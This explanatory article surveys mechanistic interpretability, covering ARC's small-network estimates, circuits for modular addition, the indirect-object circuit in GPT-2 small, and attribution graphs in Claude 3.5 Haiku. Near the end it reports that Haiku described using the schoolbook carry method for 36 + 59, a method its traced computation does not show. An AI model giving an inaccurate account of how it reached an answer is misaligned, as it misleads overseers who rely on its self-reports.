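ARC built *AlgZoo* from networks of this kind. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and each learned one of four simple tasks. ARC could explain a network with 32 parameters but not one with 432. Size alone may not be the obstacle, because one of the best-explained networks in the field, which adds whole numbers, is about 500 times larger than the one ARC could not explain.

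### Two tests of an explanation

A mechanistic estimate has to deduce a network's accuracy from its weights. According to a researcher at ARC, this means never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For example, if the activations of two neurons rise and fall together on 100 inputs, an investigator cannot assume that they do so in general, but has to deduce the correlation from the weights.

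ARC usually judges such an estimate by comparing it with random sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes how this comparison became the organisation's main goal in 2025. Sampling is hard to beat when the network is tiny. If a network is right with probability $p$, then running it on $N$ random inputs gives its accuracy to within a typical error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

Running the 432-parameter network on ten thousand samples estimates its accuracy, 95.3%, with an error of about 0.2 percentage points. Each run takes 2,880 multiplications, so the whole estimate takes about 29 million, which a laptop can do in well under a second. To pass the test, a mechanistic estimate must be at least as accurate with no more computation. A correct explanation can therefore fail if evaluating it takes too much computation.

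The other test is surprise accounting, which ARC uses to decide whether it has reached a full understanding. The total surprise is the sum, in bits, of what an explanation assumes and what it leaves unexplained. The assumptions are all the facts about the system that the explanation takes from observation without deriving them. The unexplained part is how unlikely the system's performance still looks given the explanation.

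ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* applies the method to a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs. The circuit always outputs TRUE, although its wiring looks random. Without an explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have given either answer, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Specifying that the last gate is an OR gate adds one bit to the total. But an OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, which lowers the remaining surprise to $256\log_2(1/0.75) \approx 106$ bits and the total to about 107.

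Two halves of the circuit feed into this last gate, and comparing their NOT gates reveals a regular pattern. Recording the pattern takes 15 bits and saves almost exactly as many, so on its own the pattern is nearly worthless by this measure. But another 7 bits record that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Together, the two patterns prove that the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half. One of the two must therefore be TRUE, so nothing remains to explain and the total falls to 23 bits.

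ARC says the total should be as low as the amount of optimization that produced the system. For example, picking the best of 1,024 random networks amounts to 10 bits of optimization, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Nobody can state the amount of optimization exactly for a trained network, but it cannot exceed the number of bits in the weights.

### Ten parameters

ARC has spent most of its time on the family of networks that find the position of the second-largest number. Such a network starts its $d$ neurons at zero and updates them once for each of the $n$ numbers it reads. Its answer is the position with the highest score. Its three matrices have $d + d^2 + nd$ parameters.

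| Neurons $d$ | Numbers read $n$ | Parameters | Accuracy | On-off patterns, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | about 99.99% | $2^{4} = 16$ |
| 4 | 3 | 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 | 98.5% | $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ |
| 16 | 10 | 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 | 95.3% | $2^{160} \approx 10^{48}$ |

The last column matters because each ReLU is either on, passing a positive sum through, or off, outputting zero. As long as every ReLU stays in the same state, the network only multiplies and adds, so its scores are a linear function of the inputs. The network's behaviour therefore consists of linear pieces, one for each on-off pattern that occurs. With $d$ neurons and $n$ steps, there are $dn$ states and so at most $2^{dn}$ patterns.

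The smallest network reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, which one can plot as a point in a plane. Its linear pieces are six wedges that meet at the origin. The second-largest of two numbers is simply the smaller, so the network should choose position 0 when $x_1$ is larger. Let $\Delta$ be the score for position 1 minus the score for position 0. In every wedge, ARC proved that

$$\Delta = a_0x_0 - a_1x_1,$$

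where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive numbers that differ from wedge to wedge. The network is right whenever $\Delta$ is negative for $x_1 > x_0$ and positive for $x_0 > x_1$.

For four of the wedges, it is enough to know which coefficient is larger. If both inputs are positive and $x_1 > x_0$, for instance, then $a_1 > a_0$ guarantees that $\Delta$ is negative. The other two wedges contain the diagonal $x_0 = x_1$, where the right answer changes, and here the coefficients must be almost equal. They agree to about one part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048. The network therefore switches its answer along a line at an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian to the diagonal. It goes wrong only in the sliver between the two lines, on both sides of the origin. ARC tests the network on random inputs from a bell curve, which are equally likely to lie in every direction, so the error rate is the slivers' share of the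 full circle:

$$\frac{1/2^{11}}{2\pi} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

This is very close to the error rate ARC measured. The deduction took a few operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

The explanation takes about 40 bits. ARC used 14 to check the signs of all ten parameters and whether each of the four weights connecting the neurons to one another was larger or smaller than 1 in magnitude. It used 4 to compare the coefficients in four wedges, and 22 to find that they were equal to within one part in $2^{11}$ in the other two. ARC thinks that training plausibly needed about this much optimization, since training probably had to make the coefficients near the diagonal almost equal. ARC therefore considers the network fully understood.

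The analysis also showed ARC how to build a network that never makes a mistake, by setting every weight to 1 or −1. If $u$ and $v$ are the values of its two neurons, each new number $x$ changes both at once by the rules

$$u \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(-u + v + x), \qquad v \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(u - v - x).$$

At the end, the score is $u - v$ for position 0 and $v - u$ for position 1.

Suppose the inputs are 3 and then 5. After the 3, the neurons hold 3 and 0. After the 5, the first neuron holds $\mathrm{ReLU}(-3 + 0 + 5) = 2$ and the second holds $\mathrm{ReLU}(3 - 0 - 5) = 0$. The scores are 2 for position 0 and −2 for position 1, so the network correctly chooses the 3.

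### Thirty-two parameters and the limit of checking every piece

Checking the pieces one by one worked because there were only six. Each additional number the network reads adds another layer of ReLUs, and each layer can cut every existing piece into several more, so the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth. Many of the patterns in the table never occur, but the growth is still fast enough to make the method impractical. The weights of the 432-parameter network take up 13,824 bits, so an explanation that used just one bit per piece would be longer than the weights once there were more than 13,824 pieces. It would also take far longer to evaluate than a sample of the same precision.

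ARC considered complete enumeration inadequate even at 32 parameters. Its researchers shortened the work by using approximate symmetries of the network. In the perfect ten-parameter network, the symmetry is exact. If both inputs change sign, the two neurons exchange values and $\Delta$ changes sign too, so a proof for half of the plane also covers the other half. Symmetries in a trained network are only approximate, so each one used makes the estimate less precise.

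ARC produced two estimates for the 32-parameter network, using different numbers of symmetries and different amounts of computation. Both are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC is less certain that it fully understands this network than it is for the ten-parameter one. But the analysis led to another hand-built network, which is right 99.99% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the trained one.

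### Five neurons out of sixteen

At 432 parameters, ARC changed its approach and looked for features in the values of the neurons. Neurons 2 and 4 were the easiest to identify, because they have strong connections to each other and almost none from the rest. Leaving out small weights, and after a rescaling that does not change what the network computes, their rules are

$$h_2 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 + h_4), \qquad h_4 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(x - h_2 - h_4),$$

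where $x$ is the new number. Given the numbers 2, 5 and 3, the two neurons go through these values:

| New number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the current one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the current number exceeds that maximum. Both treat zero as the starting maximum. Their sum is always the largest number so far.

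Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the current one. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves the previous number out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. Omitting one position is useful for this task because the maximum drops to the second-largest value if the omitted number is the largest, and otherwise stays the same. For example, the maximum of 2, 5 and 3 drops to 3 only if the 5 is omitted.

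ARC used the same idea to build a network by hand that computes all ten of these maxima and is right 99% of the time. It has 22 neurons and, counted by the same formula, 726 parameters. It is larger and more accurate than the trained network, yet its builders know what its neurons are for. So the larger of two networks for the same task can be easier to understand. However, this compares a designed network with a trained one, so it doesn't show what training would produce at 726 parameters.

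The features did not lead to an estimate of the trained network's accuracy. ARC had relied on weak connections to isolate five neurons, but most of the other eleven connect densely to one another. It also could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network. Even its description of the five neurons was approximate, and the terms it neglected matter more for the more complex neurons. Such approximations are a serious problem for estimating accuracy, because a network that is right 95.3% of the time probably makes many of its mistakes in close cases, where small errors decide the outcome. ARC expects that a solution would have to combine features with the symmetry-based checking that worked at 32 parameters, and largely automate the process.

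### What readers and later research added

ARC published this network as a challenge to find a method that estimates the network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. The method must do so on average over many copies of the network with noise added to their weights, so that one lucky guess does not count.

Several readers of the forum LessWrong took it up. One fitted the signals that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the network's own neurons with the formula

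$$a(\delta)\,M + b(\delta)\,\max(S, 0),$$

where $M$ is the largest number so far, $S$ the second-largest, and $\delta$ how many steps ago the largest arrived. The fit accounts for 99.2% of the variation, though nearer 95% for some subsets of the data. It also agrees with ARC's account, because a maximum that omits one position equals $M$ unless the largest number arrived exactly there, in which case it equals $S$. The reader had not examined ten of the other neurons and did not know how the network keeps track of where the second-largest number was.

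Keane looked at the network as a whole and found that almost every ablation hurt its accuracy badly, so it has no idle neurons to discard. But when Keane set every input except the two largest to zero, the network was right 100% of the time. On these simplified inputs, the set of active ReLUs is fairly predictable from the positions of the two numbers, and once that set is known, the remaining steps combine into a single matrix. Each ordered pair of positions has its own matrix, so ten positions give 90 matrices. The network also works differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest.

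Keane's simplification makes the mechanism visible but removes the mistakes. The network is always right on the simplified inputs, which leave out the eight smaller numbers, so those numbers must cause its 4.7% error rate on ordinary inputs. Another commenter asked whether the argument could become an estimate of the accuracy, with correlations deduced from the weights and not just observed. Keane posted more code but doubted that it met the terms of the challenge.

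Judging by ARC's list of posts, nobody had solved the challenge by late September 2026. ARC did succeed with a different class of networks, those with random, untrained weights. In May 2026, its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a way to estimate the average output of these networks more efficiently than sampling can. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), describes an algorithm that starts from the distribution of the inputs and works out an approximate distribution for each layer in turn, without running the network on any examples. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes matched the precision of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

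Those networks have $5 \times 256^2 = 327{,}680$ weights, about 760 times as many as the one ARC could not fully explain. Their size helps because each neuron adds up many unrelated contributions, which makes the total predictable. For any fixed depth, the algorithm is certain to beat sampling once the layers are wide enough. Training removes this advantage by arranging the weights so that the contributions become related. ARC says that its method would have to track the specific deviations that a trained network relies on, and ARC does not yet have a way to find them. The ARC researcher quoted earlier admits that the organisation does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of this kind.

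### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a small transformer that adds two whole numbers modulo 113, so that totals wrap round to 0 after 112, as hours do on a clock. The dimensions they give imply about 226,000 weights: 131,072 in the MLP block, 65,536 in the four attention heads, and nearly all the rest in the tables that encode the inputs and read out the answer. There are $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible questions, and the network was trained on 30% of them. It first memorised these, and started to answer the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

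Nobody told the network how to add. Nanda and colleagues found that it had learned to turn each number into an angle and to add the angles. It represents a number $a$ by $\cos(w_ka)$ and $\sin(w_ka)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ sets how far round the circle one step takes you. The attention heads and the MLP block then combine the two inputs by the standard identities

$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb) - \sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb),$$
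$$\sin(w_k(a+b)) = \sin(w_ka)\cos(w_kb) + \cos(w_ka)\sin(w_kb).$$

Finally, every candidate answer $c$ receives the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct sum.

The calculation is easy to follow by hand on a clock face, with 12 in place of 113 and $k=1$. The numbers 9 and 5 become angles of 270° and 150°. The cosine of the combined angle is $0 \times (-0.87) - (-1) \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and its sine is $(-1) \times (-0.87) + 0 \times 0.5 = 0.87$. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock, and $9 + 5 = 14$ is 2 modulo 12.

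On a circle with 113 positions, a single frequency would separate neighbouring answers poorly. With $k = 1$, the right answer would score 1 and the answer next to it 0.998. The network separates them better by adding up the scores from five frequencies, $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbour about −2.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, approximate the matrix that leads from the MLP neurons to the scores, with a remainder of under 0.55%. The predicted function of $a+b$ explains between 93% and 98% of the variance in neuron activity along each direction. When they ablated the five frequencies, the network's performance fell to chance, and when they ablated all the others, it improved slightly. They also replaced the network's 1.4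 million scores, one for each pair of inputs and each candidate answer, with a weighted sum of the five cosines. This formula explained 95% of the variance in the scores and had a lower error on unseen questions than the network.

The network was so easy to understand partly because it was trained for a long time. Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit for adding angles forms while the memorised answers are still in the weights, and that a pressure towards small weights later removes those answers. Halfway through training, the network had the same number of parameters and the same task but contained both methods, so a complete description of it would presumably have been longer.

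### A second algorithm for the same sum

The explanation holds for some networks that add but not for others. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and compared two very similar designs. One was an ordinary one-layer transformer. The other had constant attention weights, so its heads could not multiply information from the two inputs together. Both placed the numbers on circles, but only the ordinary transformer added them by the method Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock.

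The other network used a method called the Pizza. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle and works out which line through the centre the point lies on. On the clock face, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 210°. Doubling the angle gives 420°, or 60°, which again means 2. Every other pair that adds up to 2 on the clock has its midpoint on the same line. For example, the midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 30°, and doubling that also gives 60°. The Clock needs multiplication, but the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLUs can compute easily.

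The Pizza has a weakness. Numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 9 and 3, have their midpoint exactly at the centre, which has no direction. So do 8 and 2, although their sum is different. The score for an answer $c$ shrinks accordingly:

$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The first factor approaches zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of a circle. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. It was right 32.8% of the time with only one circle left, and 91.4% with three.

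A formula for the wrong mechanism can still fit a network's scores fairly well. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the scores, but the Clock formula still explained about 75%. An investigator who had seen the circles and knew only the Clock could have taken that 75% as decent, if incomplete, evidence for the Clock. A pattern in the errors and an unexpected symmetry in how the scores respond to the two inputs showed that the network was using a different method. Some networks used still more complex methods, and small changes in the design could switch a network from one method to another.

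Researchers have extended the original account to other tasks with mixed success. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applied it to groups, which are sets of operations that one can perform in succession, such as the ways of rearranging a row of objects. In the proposed mechanism, the network represents each operation as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Rotations of a circle are the simplest case. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that seemed to have little in common, even for modular addition alone. Simple networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while transformers used far fewer. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that other operations in modular arithmetic are harder to analyse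 exactly, because some have no known formula to compare with the network's internals.

### From explanations to proofs

A good fit does not guarantee that a network works as described. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others therefore asked whether understanding a network's mechanism could shorten a formal proof of its accuracy. According to ARC's discussion of their 2024 paper on compact proofs, they trained a small transformer to find the largest of $k$ numbers, then proved several lower bounds on how often it is right. ARC's *max of k writeup* (2024) describes the network as a single attention head with no MLP block.

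Running such a network on every input proves its exact accuracy. For $k$ numbers with $n$ possible values each, this takes $n^k$ runs, or 6.25 million for four numbers between 1 and 50. At the other extreme, proving that the network is right at least 0% of the time takes no computation. Gross and colleagues found proofs between these extremes that used the network's structure to reach a tighter bound for a given proof length. Proof length and tightness together therefore measure how much an explanation has captured, without relying on anyone's judgement.

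The shorter proofs gave looser bounds, and ARC doubts that the approach can work for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way the parts might interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose the right answer leads by a margin of 1, and the explanation ignores ten influences that can each shift the margin by 0.2 in either direction. In the worst case they add up to 2, so the proof cannot rule out a mistake. But if their directions are unrelated, they will typically add up to only about $0.2\sqrt{10} \approx 0.6$, and the answer will usually be right.

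ARC instead assumes that influences are unrelated until someone points out a reason why they are not. For the network that finds the largest number, an estimate made this way came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did. But the estimate can be wrong, because an overlooked pattern in the ten influences could make them all push the same way.

### One standard for both networks

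Most of the evidence for the trigonometric account would not count under ARC's rules. Nanda and colleagues ran the network on its inputs, observed how the neurons responded, and fitted the weights of the five cosines to the network's actual scores. They showed convincingly what the network does, but did not deduce from its weights that it must be accurate. ARC acknowledges this earlier work as an attempt at full understanding, but does not think the field is close to fully understanding the *AlgZoo* networks by ARC's own standard. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) likewise holds that a complete understanding of how transformers do modular addition remains out of reach, particularly in theory.

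The comparison with sampling is also hard to apply to the larger network. It has only 12,769 possible sums, so trying them all gives its exact accuracy, and a mechanistic estimate would have to take less computation than that. The 432-parameter network accepts any ten real numbers, so no one can try every input, and its mechanistic estimate is compared only with sampling.

Surprise accounting applies to both, and a rough calculation shows how compact an explanation of the addition network would have to be. A random guess among 113 answers has a 1/113 chance of being right, so each correct answer carries $\log_2 113 \approx 6.8$ bits of surprise, and all 12,769 together carry about 87,000. Naming five frequencies out of 56 takes only about 22 bits, but the explanation must also establish that the weights carry out the identities at those frequencies. Checking the sign of each of the 226,000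 weights, at one bit each, would take more bits than leaving the answers unexplained. A successful explanation would have to derive the behaviour of many weights from a few regularities. The approximations that Nanda and colleagues found suggest that such regularities exist, but the total number of bits needed to explain the whole network is unknown.

By ARC's standard, neither network is fully explained, so the contrast between them is weaker than it first appears. Still, the larger network has a short formula that can take its place, while the smaller one does not. For the smaller network, researchers have named five neurons, fitted a few signals well, and described how it behaves on inputs where it makes no mistakes. The larger network has 500 times as many parameters, so if opacity grew with parameter count, the larger network would be the harder one to explain.

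Some of the difference may come from the investigators' mathematical tools. Mathematicians have used sines and cosines to analyse repeating patterns for two centuries, and the weights became much simpler to describe once Nanda and colleagues used them. There may be an equally suitable way to describe the 432-parameter network that nobody has found. The effort behind the two analyses is also hard to compare, although ARC's was substantial.

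Depth is another possible reason, since the smaller network applies its weights ten times in a row while the larger one has a single layer. ARC's results fit this explanation. The number of linear pieces grows exponentially with depth, and ARC's algorithm for random networks gets worse with depth but better with width. But Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same mechanism when they trained addition networks with other numbers of layers. Extra layers may not make a network much harder to explain when the task doesn't require a long chain of steps. A network that receives ten numbers one at a time does need such a chain, because it must carry everything it needs from each number through all the later steps.

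## Mechanisms found in large language models and how much they cover

Nanda and colleagues found a short formula that could replace the addition network, but nobody has found one for a language model, which performs thousands of tasks with one set of weights. Researchers have instead looked for the parts of a model that produce single behaviours. The strength of a claim to have reverse-engineered such a behaviour depends on its coverage: which inputs were tested, how much of the behaviour the account reproduces, and what it leaves unexplained.

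### Induction heads

Many transformers can continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. After the random words "blue fork seven rain blue", such a model predicts "fork", because "fork" followed "blue" the first time. The attention heads that do this are called induction heads.

To decide how much weight each token gets, a head computes a query for the current token and a key for every token up to it. Both are lists of $d$ numbers. At position $t$, the weight on position $s$ is

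$$a_{t,s} = \frac{e^{\,q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{r\le t} e^{\,q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt{d}}},$$

which is large where the key $k_s$ matches the query $q_t$. Induction uses two heads in different layers:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head gives most of its weight to the token just before the current one. At "fork", it adds a record of "blue" to the stream.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "blue". The key at "fork" now includes the record of "blue", so the two match, and "fork" gets most of the weight.
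3. The induction head copies "fork" into the stream at the second "blue", which raises its score as the next word.

Without the earlier head, the key at "fork" would contain nothing about "blue". *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes the same two-step process in a small model that matches items with labels. The first layer merges each item with the label next to it, and the second finds the matching item and copies its label.

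*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head by its behavior, which is to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. More than one mechanism could produce this behavior, and the paper reports signs of a second one in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

Later work confirms that these heads are common, but it is less clear how much depends on any one of them. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined eight small open models and found heads in all of them with matching scores between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. In three of the models, ablating the strongest induction head damaged copying more than ablating any of 24 randomly chosen heads. In the GPT-2 family the effect was weak or absent, possibly because other heads do the same job.

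The mechanism is best understood for repeated random sequences, a narrow range of inputs. In ordinary text, many other factors affect which word a model predicts, and the mechanism covers only the predictions that come from repetition.

### Picking the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied a behaviour closer to ordinary language. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". They tested GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) on sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

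A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains. The heads that Wang and colleagues found do roughly this:

| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal its position |
| Previous-token heads | Record "John" at the word after the first "John" |
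| Induction heads | Use that record to detect the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads | At the last word, steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are ablated |

The researchers worked backwards from the output. For each head, they ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced what the head sent along one path with what it would have sent if the sentence had contained three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell, that path had carried information about the answer. Surprisingly, the S-inhibition heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself, much as a programmer might pass a pointer instead of the data.

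The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%, which is a lot for one simple behaviour. If every behaviour needed 26 heads of its own, the model would have room for only five behaviours, so the same heads must take part in many others.

To measure how much the 26 heads explain, Wang and colleagues fixed all the other heads at their average outputs. The right name's score exceeded the wrong name's by an average of 3.56 in the whole model and 3.10 in the circuit, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

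This figure overstates how much the circuit explains, for two reasons. First, the averages came from similar sentences with other names, so the ablated heads could still signal that a name should come next. The circuit therefore explains the choice between "Mary" and "John", but not why the model produces a name at all. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task is only 79.7%, probably because the model sometimes ranks "Mary" above "John" but another word above both. Second, the MLP blocks stayed on throughout, and their contribution remained unexplained. The model still does well when any single block except the first is removed, but it fails when all the later ones are removed together.

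The backup heads revealed a deeper problem. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers, the preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because heads that normally do something else took over. An account can therefore reproduce a behaviour well and still miss parts that would matter under other conditions. They made this into a test. If $M$ is the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $K$ any set of heads in the circuit, then a complete circuit should keep

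$$\left|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)\right|$$

small for every $K$, meaning that the circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage. They did so for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst cases found sets for which the difference reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire preference for the right name. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's performance, closer than the 26 heads did, and was plainly less complete.

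The explanation did predict a mistake. If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", then repeating "Mary" as well should make it err more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" increased how often the model favored the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding a sentence about John instead reduced it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and that they do not fully understand how the circuit behaves on them.

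Later research revised two early explanations. Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads hedge against wrong predictions. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) credits McDougall and colleagues with a fuller explanation, in which such heads are part of a general mechanism that suppresses copying. The original guess about the backup heads was that they came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. But *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports redundant heads in small transformers trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause of redundancy.

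### The same methods at 70 billion parameters

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried these methods on Chinchilla, a model about 600 times larger, with 70 billion parameters. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, specifically how it gets from the right answer to the right letter, A, B, C or D, rather than how it knows the facts. Versions of Chinchilla with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters cannot do this. They score 25% and 26% when they must give the letter, about what guessing would achieve, while the largest version scores 68%.

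The methods worked at this size. The final scores are a sum of contributions from the model's 5,120 heads and 80 MLP blocks, apart from a common scaling factor, so Lieberum and colleagues could measure how much each one directly raised the correct letter's score relative to the other letters' scores. They found that 45 of them, 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks, supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. They ran the model on one question and replaced the outputs of these 45 parts with their outputs from a run on another question. The model mostly gave the answer to the other question, with nearly its usual accuracy.

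That result shows the information about the answer passes through these parts, but not how it gets there. The test would succeed for any set of parts that forms a bottleneck near the output, even if everything before it were unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues traced some of the earlier steps, including heads that carry information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt, but described the rest of the circuit as undiscovered. They also limited the study to 6 subjects on which Chinchilla does especially well.

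The most interesting of the 45 parts are the correct-letter heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it. The varying parts of their queries and keys can each be reduced to three numbers without any loss of performance on normal questions. In this three-dimensional space, the keys for A, B, C and D sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query points towards the corner for the right answer.

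This suggested that the three numbers encode an item's place in a list, such as "second item". If so, the reduced heads should work with other labels too. Lieberum and colleagues found that it made little difference to change the line breaks to full stops or semicolons, or to remove the opening sentence of the prompt. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the reduced heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance, measured by the model's loss. With the labels 1 to 4, the model itself did badly and the heads seemed not to contribute. So the three numbers reflect partly the place in the list and partly the particular letters.

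Finding the parts was therefore easier than saying what they represent. There were few parts, and three numbers were enough to describe how the heads behaved on ordinary questions. The trouble came from inputs outside the range the researchers had used to build their description. A researcher who had tested only A, B, C and D would have thought the explanation was nearly complete.

### Sparse autoencoders and their residue

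Heads and MLP blocks are coarse units, because each takes part in many unrelated behaviours. Single neurons are often no better, since superposition spreads one feature over many of them. Researchers therefore train a second, simpler network to split the model's activity into features. The most common kind is a sparse autoencoder. It takes a list of numbers $x$ from inside the model and computes

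$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a.$$

The list $a$ is much longer than $x$, with one entry per candidate feature. Training adjusts the two matrices so as to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |a_i|.$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy of the original activity, and the second keeps most features at zero. In the ideal case, each moment of the model's activity becomes a short list such as "Texas, a capital city, end of a sentence". The model still uses the residue, $x-\hat{x}$, which the features fail to reproduce. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter list and usually a larger residue. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, lists this trade-off among the method's main limitations. Barez and colleagues add several others, including duplicate features and features that differ between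 training runs with different random starts.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traces how one feature affects the next with a related tool called a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from the residual stream and imitate the output of the MLP blocks, rather than copying the activity at one place, so a researcher can substitute them for the blocks. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million features, of which 235 were active for an average token, and left a normalised error of 21.7%.

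Losing a fifth of the activity matters because even small errors accumulate over many layers. Ameisen and colleagues had a more accurate transcoder for an 18-layer research model, with an error of 11.5%. When they replaced all the model's MLP blocks with the transcoder's features, it predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of their test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, on which the original model was more than 80% confident.

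For this reason they study one prompt at a time, using an attribution graph. They add the missing residue back as separate "error nodes" and fix every head's attention weights at the values they had on that prompt. The altered model then gives exactly the same output as the original. Between features, it only multiplies and adds, so the influence of an active feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is simply

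$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection on that prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections. A program removes the least important nodes, which typically makes the graph ten times smaller at the cost of a fifth of the behaviour it explains. People then group similar features by hand.

The output matches exactly only because error nodes add back whatever the features missed. These nodes have no incoming connections, so the graph can't trace the error any further back. Fixing the attention weights leaves out another part of the computation. In an induction head, the crucial step is the match between query and key that directs attention to "fork". An attribution graph could show information about "fork" moving to the output, but not why the head attended to it.

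### Two mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies attribution graphs to a wide range of behaviours in Haiku. One of its simplest examples is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have stored the association between Dallas and Austin, or it might first work out the state and then its capital.

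The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly. To test the two-step route in the original model, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model gave the capitals of other states. *ADAG* (2026) cites very similar two-step circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, so the mechanism is not unique to one model. It also describes software that automatically groups and labels the features in such graphs, which may remove some of the manual work.

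For 36 + 59, the graph shows two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other finds the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives one ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method people learn at school, but it does not appear in the graph.

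The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active in text that contains no written sum. In one academic citation, it helped the model predict 1995 as the year of publication by adding 36, the journal's volume number, to 1959, the year before its first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. Researchers do not yet know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

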